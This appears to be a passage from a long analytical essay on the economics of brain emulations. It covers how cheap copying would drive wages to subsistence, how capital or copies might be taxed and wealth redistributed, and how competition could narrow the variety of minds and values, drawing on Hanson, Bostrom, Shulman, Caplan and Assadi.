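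Counting by clan gives almost the opposite answer. The clan of a million has by far the largest income in the table, though each member has only enough to keep running. Hanson argued in 1994 that this needn't be bad from the clan's point of view, because its members have shown that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure without them.

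Hanson's list of the poor also included people who don't exist. In the model, a wage floor of 10 prevents 9,900 copies per human from being made, and these missing copies have no money at all. Hughes, who thought that only existing people have rights, would leave them out. Hanson also wondered whether the few humans whose rare abilities would still earn a good wage would count as rich if they owned nothing else.

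### What Hughes and Hanson wanted

Hughes wanted wealth to go from rich to poor, whatever their number or form: "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". He supported a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. He disliked talk of the "deserving poor" because he thought rough equality was desirable whatever anyone deserves. Hanson found "equal society" too vague to endorse and asked, "Equal in what?"

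Hughes's answer is more definite than Hanson acknowledged. If neither number nor form matters, each person counts separately, by what that person has. But Hughes may not have liked the implication that nearly all the poor are copies and any human with modest savings is rich. When Hanson pressed him, he admitted he didn't know whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones, and called this a serious problem for the future.

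Hanson himself leaned toward counting beings who might exist, and toward treating copies mostly as separate people because they would diverge so quickly. He thought a human's ability to earn a good wage should matter only for the income it brings. He also thought the higher cost of keeping a human alive should count for something, but much less if that human had refused to become an emulation, since emulations would be cheaper to help. He added that nobody should feel very confident about such opinions.

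Hughes agreed that copies should be treated separately, unless they were linked so tightly that they shared one consciousness. He also agreed that refusing to convert weakens a human's claim, and compared this to refusing a treatment that would cure a disability. But he worried about a politics that blamed everyone who stayed human for their own misfortune.

The medical comparison is too simple, at least for the first emulations, because the scan would destroy the brain. Someone who believes the emulation would be a different person would have to choose between staying hungry and dying.

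### Who pays a tax on copies

Hanson's leanings suggest that money should flow mostly from humans to copies, but his 1994 proposal would tax copies to compensate humans who lose out. In the model, a tax of 1 per copy raises the most revenue. Each copy then pays half its wage of 2, and a human with an average share of capital, who already has 5,002 a year, receives about 2,500 more. In his closing remarks, Hanson called a transfer from emulations to humans "unfortunate but perhaps politically necessary".

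However, the people who pay the tax aren't quite the people it leaves worse off in the long run. A copy has 1 left with or without the tax, but the tax halves the income of capital because the owners have fewer workers to employ. The owners therefore bear much of the burden, along with the 7,500 copies per human who never run.

That is true only if the tax comes early. If a government introduced it after the population had reached 10,000, three quarters of the copies couldn't pay and would have to stop running or find someone to support them.

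### Three ways to share the income from capital

Copies would not pay a tax on capital income. In the unregulated case, the owners of capital receive 10,000 a year for each original human. If a government took 1 percent of this and divided it equally among the originals, each would get 100, as much as a worker earned before there were any copies. A human who owns nothing would have 101, including a wage of 1, while someone with an average share of capital would pay 100 in tax and get 100 back.

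The rate would have to be much higher at the start, when wages have already fallen but capital income hasn't grown much.

| Population | Wage lost per human | Capital income per human | Tax rate that replaces the lost wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 2,500 | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

The rate peaks at 25 percent, when there are only three copies for each human. By then people have lost half their wages, while the owners have only doubled their income. The political difficulty would therefore come long before the economy was rich enough to make the payment trivial.

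In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey similar proposals for an economy in which AI does the work. They note that an equal payment to everyone leaves the gaps between incomes as wide as before, so its effect on inequality depends on who funds it. They also warn that a fixed sum soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. If capital grew tenfold in the model, 1 percent of capital income would come to 1,000 per original, while a fixed payment would stay at 100.

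The copies, who are nearly the whole population, get nothing from this scheme. Suppose instead that the government takes all the capital income and pays an equal share to every mind, human or copy, while copying remains free. At a population of 10,000, everyone gets a wage of 1 and a dividend of 1, which together are twice what a copy costs to run, so clans and lenders gain by making more. Each new copy adds less to output than it costs to run, but it also collects a dividend at everyone else's expense.

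Copying stops only when the population reaches 40,000. The wage is then 0.5, the dividend is 0.5, and every copy is back at subsistence. Humans are worse off, because an income of 1 buys a tenth of the food and shelter they need. Output has doubled to 40,000, and all of it is spent on the population's upkeep.

A smaller dividend fails in the same way. If a 10 percent tax on capital income is shared among all minds, the population rises to 12,100 and every copy still has 1. The extra workers raise the capital owners' income before tax from 10,000 to 11,000, so the owners still keep 9,900 after tax. Most of the money meant for the copies goes back to the owners through cheaper labour.

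If the government pays out all the capital income but holds the population at 10,000, everyone has 2 a year, and no new copies arrive to reduce that amount. With the population held at 400, everyone would have 10, just enough for a human to live on.

Sharing wealth equally per person therefore requires a rule about adding people. This applies to humans too. Trammell and Patel suggest in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future could belong to the people with the highest birth rates. That would take large families generations, but it might take copies only months.

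Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for a basic income. If digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit, the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to run, because the amount that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

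One way to avoid rewarding copying is to give each original a single claim that its whole clan shares. A clan of a million would split one payment of 100. But this treats the clan as one person, and Hanson and Hughes both thought that copies soon become separate people. A government that agrees with them and wants to pay each copy enough to matter has to limit the number of copies.

### Can a government tax capital?

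Economists have recently argued about this in relation to AI rather than emulations. The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless redistribution or a shock such as a war intervenes, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich built more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. This no longer happens once machines can replace workers, so Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

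Cheap copying removes the correction too, because extra capital then pays for more copies instead of raising wages for long.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers their endpoint, where labour receives almost none of the world's income, an extreme case. It requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people or that capital keep growing forever, even though AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year. This objection is weaker against emulations, since a copy of a lawyer is a nearly perfect substitute for her. In the model, labour's share of output stays at half, but nearly all of it goes to copies, who spend it on hardware.

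Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. This is a serious worry early in the transition, when most humans still live on wages. It hardly applies by the end of the unregulated case, because the wage can't stay below a copy's upkeep. The tax would instead mean less capital, fewer copies and slower growth.

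The amount of growth lost depends heavily on the tax rate. Suppose that capital would otherwise grow by 10 percent a year, and that saving falls in proportion to the tax. After a century, a 1 percent tax on capital income leaves the economy about 9 percent smaller than it would have been, while a 50 percent tax leaves it at about one hundredth of that size. Replacing lost wages is therefore cheap once the economy is large, but making everyone equal could be very expensive.

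The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that a very small tax could keep every human in enormous comfort, and he doesn't see why it should matter that somebody else owns a galaxy. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital as well as the income, because they think ownership brings power. Zvi accepts that this is a good reason to fear inequality. His larger doubt is whether AIs much more capable than humans would respect human property at all.

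Owners can also move their capital abroad to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax in one by sending all new investment to the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, and after one year if it earns 100 percent. In an economy growing as fast as Hanson expects, owners could move most of their wealth before a parliament finished debating the tax. Growiec and colleagues mention a partial answer, which is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, wherever it keeps its machines.

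Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Trammell and Patel doubt that land taxes could contain inequality, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. But that share could be plenty to replace lost wages. If resources earned 5 percent of the model's output, they would bring in 1,000 per human at the end of the unregulated case, ten times the payment of 100. At a population of 100, they would bring in 100, just enough to cover the lost wage of 90. At a population of 4, they would bring in only 20, when the lost wage is already 50.

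Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would tax consumption first, because a constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. They would tax AI capital directly only once AI systems used much of the economy's output for things that no human consumes. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent.

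Emulations are hard to fit into this sequence. If the hardware that runs a copy counts as consumption, a consumption tax falls on people who have nothing to spare and works like a tax on copies. If it counts as a business expense, owners have a reason to report their own luxuries as the cost of running a copy. A workable tax would probably exempt a fixed amount of computing per registered copy, so it too would need an accurate count of copies.

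### Buying shares before wages fall

People could also protect themselves, as Hanson advised in 1994, by owning a broad mix of assets before their wages fell. In the model this looks cheap. At the start, a hundredth of the average share of capital brings in 1 a year, so at an interest rate of 5 percent it costs 20, a fifth of a year's wage. By the end it brings in 100 a year, enough to replace the entire lost wage.

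That price holds only if investors don't see the change coming. Once they do, the same shares could cost as much as 2,000, or twenty years' wages. Nobody would then pay much for a fraction of a worker's future earnings either, so Hanson's idea of swapping those earnings for shares also works only early. Insurance against lost wages has a similar limit, because an insurer can pay everyone at once only if it owns things that gain value when wages collapse. It would therefore have to hold the same shares on its customers' behalf.

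Many people would be left with nothing. Trammell and Patel report that the poorer half of Americans own about 1 percent of the public shares held by American households. If capital in the model were that unequal, the average person in the poorer half would still end up with 201 a year, twice the original wage. But 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

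Some assets might not help their owners much. Hanson suggested buying real estate, among other things, but Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain value from automation, since it contributes nothing to making computers or robots. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because poor countries' main advantage has been plenty of workers whom better equipment could make more productive. Emulations would remove that advantage as thoroughly as other forms of automation.

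A government could give shares to people who have none. Hughes told Hanson that he would welcome giving mutual fund shares to everyone, in rich and poor countries alike. Economists now call this universal basic capital. Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as insurance against uncertainty about AI, along with state investment funds and "windfall clauses", in which companies promise to share any exceptional profits. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, or inequality would return.

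Such a rule would protect a human from a bad decision, but it wouldn't provide for copies made later. If each new copy received shares from the public fund, copying would dilute everyone's holding, as it does with the dividend. If copies received none, all humans could have equal shares and there would still be a working population that owned only what it saved or what its makers gave it.

### How much redistribution to expect

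All these schemes assume a government that wants to share the wealth. In *Em Redistribution*, a blog post he wrote while finishing *The Age of Em*, Hanson tried to predict what a society of emulations would actually do, based largely on what people redistribute now.

Hanson observes that people differ in income between nations, between generations and within families, yet most political argument concerns the average incomes of different families in one nation at one time. He says this gap is among the smallest, and in the United States only a third as large as the gap between siblings. A commenter on his post objected that the research behind this figure compared adult siblings with whole groups of adult siblings, so it doesn't show how unequal households are, which is what the usual statistics measure. The objection weakens Hanson's claim about the gap's size, but people still care much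 more about some inequalities than others.

By analogy, Hanson expects emulations to leave inequality within a clan to the clan, and to do little about gaps between generations or city-states. The remaining inequality is between clans, which could differ in average income or in size. Governments almost never take from large families to help small ones, so Hanson expects little redistribution by clan size, even though sizes would differ enormously. In *The Future of Inequality*, he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation. Average incomes would differ less than they do today because most wages would be near subsistence, so he expects less redistribution overall.

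He also reports that large increases in top tax rates over the last two centuries have mostly followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. The top American rate jumped from 15 to 67 percent in 1917. He takes this as weak evidence that redistribution in a city of emulations might depend on how often it fought large, expensive wars.

If the same system included humans, it would transfer money from them to emulations, because typical emulations would have less money than the poorest humans. Allowing for higher human living costs would reduce these transfers, but Hanson thinks the system might then encourage or even require humans to become emulations before receiving aid. In the model, feeding and housing one human costs 10 a year, which is enough to run ten copies.

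Hanson expects that many humans would each create a few emulations and endow them well, while a small number of very successful humans would give rise to huge clans of poor copies. Transfers based on individual income would then move money from the descendants of less successful humans to those of more successful ones.

Hanson's prediction is based on societies in which nobody could copy themselves at will. Governments may ignore family size today because it has little effect on strangers. If a few clans held nearly every job in a trade, the workers they displaced would have a reason to object to the clans' size. Another commenter asked why a government strong enough to tax investors wouldn't also regulate the number of copies. If the model is right, aid to copies would bring them no lasting gain without such regulation.

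### Minds that gain more from the same money

So far the copies' claim to aid has depended on their poverty. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might also become "super-beneficiaries", who gain far more than humans from the same resources. This is their politer term for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising total well-being would require sacrificing everyone else to them.

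Three of the nine apply to ordinary emulations. Digital minds can multiply until their combined claims exceed those of all humans, they can live well on much less, and the rich ones can run fast enough to experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year.

The remaining routes require somebody to design or alter minds. Humans evolved to feel boredom, hunger and a great deal of pain, but engineers might leave these out and create pleasures stronger than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that pain evolved to be more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal can improve its reproductive prospects nearly as much. Engineered minds needn't have this imbalance.

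If well-being means getting what one wants, engineers could build minds that want very little, such as only that at least fourteen stars exist. They might instead try to build minds with extraordinarily strong desires, though Shulman and Bostrom find it hard to say how to compare the strength of desires across minds. Giving every mind equal weight would count a digital thermostat as much as a person, while weighting minds by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". If well-being consists of things like knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could also have more of those than humans.

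The last route is to change the size of minds. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets larger, many tiny minds would produce the most well-being. If it grows faster, a few giant ones would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Even then, human brains might be wasteful, since much of the brain processes detailed vision, yet blind people are just as conscious as anyone else.

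All nine routes are speculative to some degree, but digital minds' low living costs alone would make it hard to favour humans if the aim is to help where it does the most good. Shulman and Bostrom consider several reasons for favouring humans anyway. Humans might have more bargaining power, or a community might be entitled to put its own members first. But people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression, and a digital mind that works as somebody's adviser or assistant may belong to the community more than a human stranger on another continent does. Emulations would be so similar to humans that it is especially hard to justify treating them worse for being different.

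### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it might be more than 90 percent as good as humans having everything, because an economy full of digital minds would be astronomically rich. Someone unsure which moral view is correct gives up little by accepting the split, and so do two sides who would otherwise fight. They add that any agreement should guard against creating minds in extreme misery, which nearly every moral view condemns.

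How much a given share provides each human depends on how rich the economy becomes. At the end of the unregulated case, 0.01 percent of output is 2 a year per human, a fifth of what food and shelter cost. A share of 1 percent would provide 200, the average human income before copying began. For 0.01 percent to provide that much, output would have to be a hundred times larger. The argument still works with a share of 1 percent, since the other side keeps 99 percent, but a treaty that fixed the share at 0.01 percent too early would leave the people it was meant to protect unable to afford food and shelter.

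The harder problem is keeping the bargain once humans are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They ask whether designing minds to agree would be wrong, just as many people think it would be wrong to engineer a child's loyalties before birth. They answer that whoever builds a mind from scratch has to give it some preferences, and might as well choose ones with good consequences.

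This defence doesn't work for emulations, because an emulation already has preferences from the original. Editing them to favour the bargain would override a person's existing values. A government could instead allow copies only of people who already support the bargain, but it would then be choosing which kinds of people could make up nearly the whole population.

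## Keeping a variety of minds and values

If a government doesn't choose which people make up the population, lenders and employers will, and they would choose for skill and price. That could make a society of copies less varied in three ways. Most copies could come from a few originals, so strangers would share childhood memories. Even copies of many different originals could hold the same values, because lenders had looked for the same attitude to work in everyone. Copies could also live alike, with the same hours, ages and pastimes.

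A society can lose one kind of variety and keep another. A thousand originals might all be tireless and untroubled by deletion, while three copies of one woman might become a nun, a soldier and a farmer, given forty years each.

Copying reduces the number of originals because copies of whoever is slightly better at a job than anyone else can do all of it. It also narrows values, because the copies come from people who accept the terms on offer, and ways of life, because a copy on a subsistence wage can pay only for what keeps it working. Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes a surgeon whose employer lets her have one good night's sleep and one holiday, then saves her in that state. Whenever a copy tires, the employer starts a new one from the saved state, so every copy remembers the same holiday and never takes another.

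### What copying selects for

Hanson expected in 1994 that copying would favour people who work for little, accept deletion and spend money only where it brings a return. The small model shows why low wages favour the workers most willing to accept them, but it doesn't fully explain why copying would favour the other two traits.

Suppose it costs 1 to make a copy and try it out in a risky business. The copy has a 5 percent chance of earning 30 and a 95 percent chance of failing, in which case its owner evicts it from its hardware. A clan that makes a thousand such copies spends 1,000, loses about 950 of the copies and earns about 1,500. A clan whose members regard eviction as death will turn this down and grow more slowly. Hanson expected the future to belong to people who find eviction not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Alexander adds that the forecast hardly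 depends on whether these people are right about eviction, since a few willing clans are enough for it to come true.

Hanson bases the claim about spending on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, a 1990 paper in the *American Economic Review* by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. In Hanson's reading, if children inherit their parents' values, the values that survive after enough generations are those that support the largest population the technology can sustain.

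Suppose that in the model the members of one lineage each spend 1.1 a year, including 0.1 on music lessons that do nothing for their work, while the members of another spend 1. The musical lineage stops growing when the wage falls to 1.1, at a population of about 8,300. The thrifty one still gains from copying, so it keeps growing until the population reaches 10,000 and the wage falls to 1. Each musical copy is then 0.1 short every year, and its lineage has to give up the lessons or shrink. If the lessons had raised the copies' productivity by more than 10 percent, the thrifty lineage would have shrunk instead. Selection therefore removes only what Hanson calls "frills", which here means spending that doesn't raise productivity enough to pay for itself.

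A lineage that copies itself slightly faster than others can become a majority if its advantage lasts. If it starts as 1 in 1,000 of the population and makes 5 percent more copies per generation than everyone else, it reaches half the population after about 142 generations. This is because the ratio of its members to other people starts at 1:999 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Starting from 1 in a million only doubles the time, to about 283 generations. For humans, at 28 years a generation, 142 generations take about 4,000 years, during which laws, religions and technologies would change many times, but for emulations that copy themselves once a month, they take about twelve years.

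Copies also inherit values more reliably than children do. Parents may try to raise a child to love hard work and fail, but a copy starts with all its predecessor's attitudes. Hanson thought ideas picked up from other people would therefore have less effect on the outcome.

But exact copying also limits selection, which can only choose among people who have been scanned. Once the cheapest capable clan has filled a trade, values in that trade can change only as fast as people change with age or under extreme conditions. Hanson thought somebody might speed this up with drugs or even torture, restarting each trial from the same saved mind. He didn't advocate this, and suspected that ordinary people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

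### A thousand originals that count as four

In 1994 Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job. That would happen if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an emulation, or if hardware was so cheap that the earliest emulations ran very fast. A lawyer who ran at a hundred times human speed would gain a century of practice in one year, so later arrivals would struggle to get hired.

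*The Age of Em* allows for more originals. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects a few hundred people, or perhaps as many as a thousand, to found clans of billions or even trillions. He thinks that number of originals would provide all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needs. To illustrate such a society, Alexander imagines a copy of Elon Musk going to a bar with another copy, where a third already knows what they drink. When one of them wants to ask out a copy of Taylor Swift, he looks up how often her copies accept dates with his.

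The number of clans is a poor measure of variety if one clan is enormous. A better measure is the effective number of originals, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the clans' shares. That sum is the chance that two copies picked at random come from the same original. The table shows the measure for 1,000 clans, using illustrative shares rather than forecasts. One clan is larger than the others, which are all equal in size.

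| Share of the largest clan | Chance that two copies have the same original | Effective number of originals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (all equal) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 92.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 81% | 1.2 |

When one clan holds half of all copies, two strangers are as likely to share an original as they would be in a society of four equal clans. This effective number of four is the right measure for the risk that one flaw or swindle affects much of the population at once, but it gives small clans almost no weight. Another common measure, based on entropy, gives an effective number of about 63 for the same society. For someone who only wants to know whether a rare kind of mind still exists somewhere, the relevant number is still the total of 1,000 clans.

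Selection would also affect the mix of sexes and ages. In his closing remarks on the debate with Hughes, Hanson said there might be far more male than female emulations, because men now dominate the highest levels of achievement, where buyers would look for people to copy. That dominance is weak evidence about ability, since achievement also depends on who got the training and the jobs. An economy that needs only a few hundred originals could find outstanding women for most trades, but buyers who rank people by past success would carry over today's imbalance. Chance also matters with so few originals, because if one clan makes up half of all copies, half the population has the same sex as that clan's original.

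Hanson also expected almost no children, since nobody would spend decades raising a child to do work that a copied adult could learn quickly. He wrote in 1994 that early technology also probably couldn't build a baby's brain, or scan a child's brain and simulate its growth. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest human value to change, so many copies could keep wanting children they couldn't have. According to Hanson's summary of *The Age of Em*, most emulations would be near their peak productive age, with 50 or more years of experience, so there would be few young adults either.

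### Does it pay to be different?

Two of Hanson's own arguments suggest that some variety would survive. One is that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in trades that depend on creativity.

A clan that becomes less useful as it grows will stop growing on its own. Suppose the lineage with the 5 percent advantage has it because of its unusual ideas, and loses a quarter of the original advantage each time its share of the trade rises by 5 percentage points. It would stop gaining share at 20 percent. Clients of a contract lawyer, however, may prefer uniformity. Hanson notes that standardised workers would find it easier to build a reputation, since a client who was happy with one copy knows what to expect from the next. So a trade like songwriting might support many clans, while contract law might support only one.

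Different trades would also favour different people, and Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together. If five people work well together, copying them repeatedly as a team keeps their five clans equal in size, which protects those five originals but nobody else.

Hanson's other argument is that copies would try to differ from each other. He wrote that identical twins raised together differ much more than twins raised apart, and that a member of a million-copy family should try even harder to be different, including in its values. He gave no source for the claim about twins. Even if it is right, twins have years to become different, while Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. The effect should be strongest among long-lived copies. In a comment on Econlib, Hanson said that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers,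 tools and suppliers. Employers would want to keep those workers running, and their lives would diverge.

But copies' efforts to be different wouldn't necessarily preserve variety. Hanson used the example of twins to explain how investors could find the values they wanted without torturing anybody. If a million copies each developed a slightly different attitude to work, lenders could pick the most profitable one and copy it. Their differences would then speed up selection, unless buyers wanted many kinds of people at once.

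### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan thinks Hanson misjudged whom employers would copy. He asked on Econlib (2016) why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he compared emulations to farm animals bred for docility and saw little reason to fear they would organise a rebellion. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes him as saying that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, that no standard academic theory settles that, and that at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong if employers copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves.

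Hanson accepts a milder version, allowing in *Caplan on Age of Em* that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and orders than most foragers or farmers would have. These people are still recognisably human. Hanson thinks the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to what emulations would be like. After reading about the economics of slavery, he wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a reason to expect emulations to be so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

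Whether docile or independent minds would be copied depends on the job and on who chooses. A clerk may be worth more for never arguing, but an engineer who never argues is dangerous. AI already does much of the routine work for which docility is most useful, so any jobs left for emulations would probably reward initiative more, which supports Hanson's view. But an owner worried about revolt might still prefer a slightly worse engineer who never asks for wages, and Hanson's list of highly productive people does not account for this motive. Caplan's prediction is much weaker if copies are free to refuse work and change employers.

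Caplan saw docility as good news because docile minds would be no serious threat to humanity. He has identified a real drawback of variety, since the more independent-minded the copies are, the more of them will ask why a small number of humans should own nearly all the capital.

### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the 2004 paper that Hughes recommended to Hanson as a model, Bostrom asks whether unrestrained competition leads to minds that anyone would want to exist. He describes two futures in which the economy flourishes but everything that makes life worthwhile disappears.

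In the first scenario, which Bostrom calls the mindless outsourcers, minds gradually replace their own abilities with services they buy. An emulation might start with arithmetic, which a specialised program does better, and later buy language, memory and social judgement. Programs built to a common standard also work together more easily than the idiosyncratic parts of a human brain. Each mind might eventually be little more than an "executive-module", a term Hughes quotes, which assigns tasks to other programs. Bostrom thinks such a system might not be conscious at all.

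This future requires engineers to understand the brain well enough to separate its functions, which the first emulations don't require. Tom West, commenting on Econlib, suggested that engineers would keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that engineers could remove while the rest kept working. West agreed, but thought that engineers with an endless supply of minds to experiment on would soon learn how every part worked. Hanson's reply is convincing for early emulations. His 1994 projection ended where people could substantially modify minds or split off parts of them, and Bostrom's outsourcers come after that point.

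In Bostrom's second future, minds may be complete and conscious, but they spend their time working and have given up most of what people enjoy. He suggests that humour, music, dancing and art may have evolved partly as ways of showing off. A dull or sickly person can't easily fake a good joke or a difficult dance, so such displays gave others reliable information about intelligence and health. If an employer or a partner can test a copy of someone directly, they have less need for the display. Minds that spend their time on repetitive work could then outcompete minds that still make time for music or art.

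Alexander expects much the same. *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes him as saying that the workers "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny". Hanson replies that much of what looks like waste is useful. He argues that human habits and abilities, including love and sex, exist because they helped our ancestors compete.

Bostrom's explanation suggests that Hanson's answer works for some activities but may not for others. Friendship should survive if it helps people cooperate, because copies will still need to cooperate. But an activity that was useful only because it was hard to fake could lose its value once tests become easy to run. Nobody knows how much of music or humour falls into each group.

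A life of constant work might also be pleasant for those who live it. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, gives reasons for and against this. Employers would probably select people who like work, and emulations would be free of injury, but it isn't clear whether happiness makes people work harder. If it doesn't, competition gives no reason to expect happy workers.

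Bostrom argues that if competition leads to one of these futures, only a singleton, a single authority governing the whole world, could prevent it. One country could protect minds that make time for music, but minds elsewhere would outgrow them. Banning the technology everywhere would also mean losing its benefits. He prefers an authority that changes incentives, for instance by taxing minds that have given up everything valuable and subsidising those that haven't. Enforcing a limit on copying raises the same questions of whether anyone could build such an authority and whether people should trust it.

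### Assadi's alternatives to a singleton

In *Will humanity choose its future?*, Assadi (2025) examines the more general possibility of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread this way without anyone choosing it for humanity as a whole. Assadi uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the loss when competition permanently and drastically reduces what the future could have been worth.

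He thinks digital minds could evolve in this way. Competition might give them more focus, more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Joy and fear might produce equally good work but would feel very different, so output alone is a poor guide to how selection changes a mind.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, as Bostrom says. Second, separate powers might coordinate well enough to ban practices that none of them wants, either by leaving large sums with a third party as security for keeping their word or because their values have converged. Third, defence might become much easier than attack, so that a community could ignore its competitors without being conquered. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, for example, kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years after farming had spread across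 the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

This shows that Bostrom's claim is too strong. A community of musical emulations with its own computers and power plant needs only enough income to keep its hardware running and enough security to stop others from taking it, whether or not the world's wage rises above 1. But the Andamanese were safe only until shipbuilding improved, and Assadi doesn't claim to know whether attack or defence will have the advantage in the long run.

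He also shows how to turn the argument into a rough probability. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three protections, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. Suppose, purely as an example, that someone gives a 50 percent chance of no world government, a 70 percent chance that coordination then fails too, and an 80 percent chance that defence isn't strong enough either. Multiplying these gives 28 percent. Dismissing the danger takes much more confidence in the protections. To get the result below 1 percent, someone who thought each protection equally likely would have to give each a chance of nearly 80 percent, even assuming that the others had failed.

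Late protection may also preserve the wrong values. Assadi points out that competition can change what people value before anyone can stop it. If a rare lineage can become half the population after only twelve years of monthly copying, a world government founded in the twentieth year would consult people whom competition had already selected, and they might sincerely see nothing to correct.

It is somewhat reassuring that practices that look like competitive handicaps survive for a long time today. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suggests that one reason is that technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that don't suit it. This protection would be weaker for fast emulations. To a copy running at a thousand times human speed, even a technology that changed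 every month would seem to last more than eighty years.

Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. The present world is largely a product of competition and contains many good things. He also warns that efforts to stop value erosion may fail or create other dangers. His argument therefore supports looking for ways to protect variety, but not adopting any of them regardless of its drawbacks.

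### Comparing the remedies

A cap on clan size is the most direct way to protect variety among originals. If no clan may have more than 1 percent of all copies, the effective number of originals can't fall below 100. With 1,000 clans, it could be about 925 even if one was at the limit.

Suppose one clan in the model does 10 percent more work per copy than every other clan. Without a cap, its copies can live on wages too low for anybody else, so it takes every job and output reaches 22,000. With a cap of 1 percent, ordinary clans do nearly all the work and output is about 20,000. The cap would therefore reduce output by about 9 percent while raising the number of originals from one to at least a hundred. The loss is bigger if the best clan is further ahead. Courts would also have to decide how much editing turns a copy into a member of a new clan, because owners would have a reason to make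 small changes and register the result separately. A cap would not guarantee a variety of values, since employers could choose a hundred clans that all think alike.

Subsidies could support minds that wouldn't otherwise earn their upkeep. Suppose a rare mind does 80 percent as much work as a typical copy, so its income falls 0.2 short of its upkeep each year. If such minds made up about a tenth of the population, supporting them would cost the government about 200 a year per human, or 2 percent of the income from capital. The payment per copy would have to shrink as a clan grew, because a fixed payment above 0.2 would make it profitable to copy the rare mind until it was common. Officials would also have to decide which differences deserve support, and a subsidy for unusual values might go to people who have only learned to describe their values in unusual ways.

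Storing scans would be much cheaper, because a stored mind uses no computing power. If a library held scans of ten million people, the loss of a clan would be less final than the extinction of a species, because the clan could be run again from its scans. But somebody would have to want to run them, and stored people don't live at all in the meantime.

Protected communities could preserve whole ways of life, including the customs and friendships that no single scan contains. Russell Wallace proposed one version, in which a friendly AI would guard separate regions called domains. Hughes worried about who would control the AI, and also objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to intervene, for example when a country threatens others or violates human rights. A domain that preserved an unusual culture could also preserve slavery. Residents would at least need the right to leave, and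 outsiders would need a way to check that residents could do so.

In the model, such communities needn't be poor. A copy that works half the time earns 0.5 and needs another 0.5 to live, so an average human owner's capital income of 10,000 could support 20,000 such copies. But if everyone else reinvests 1 percent more of their wealth each year, the community's share of the world's wealth halves about every seventy years, even while it gets richer. The shrinking share becomes a danger only if someone attacks the community.

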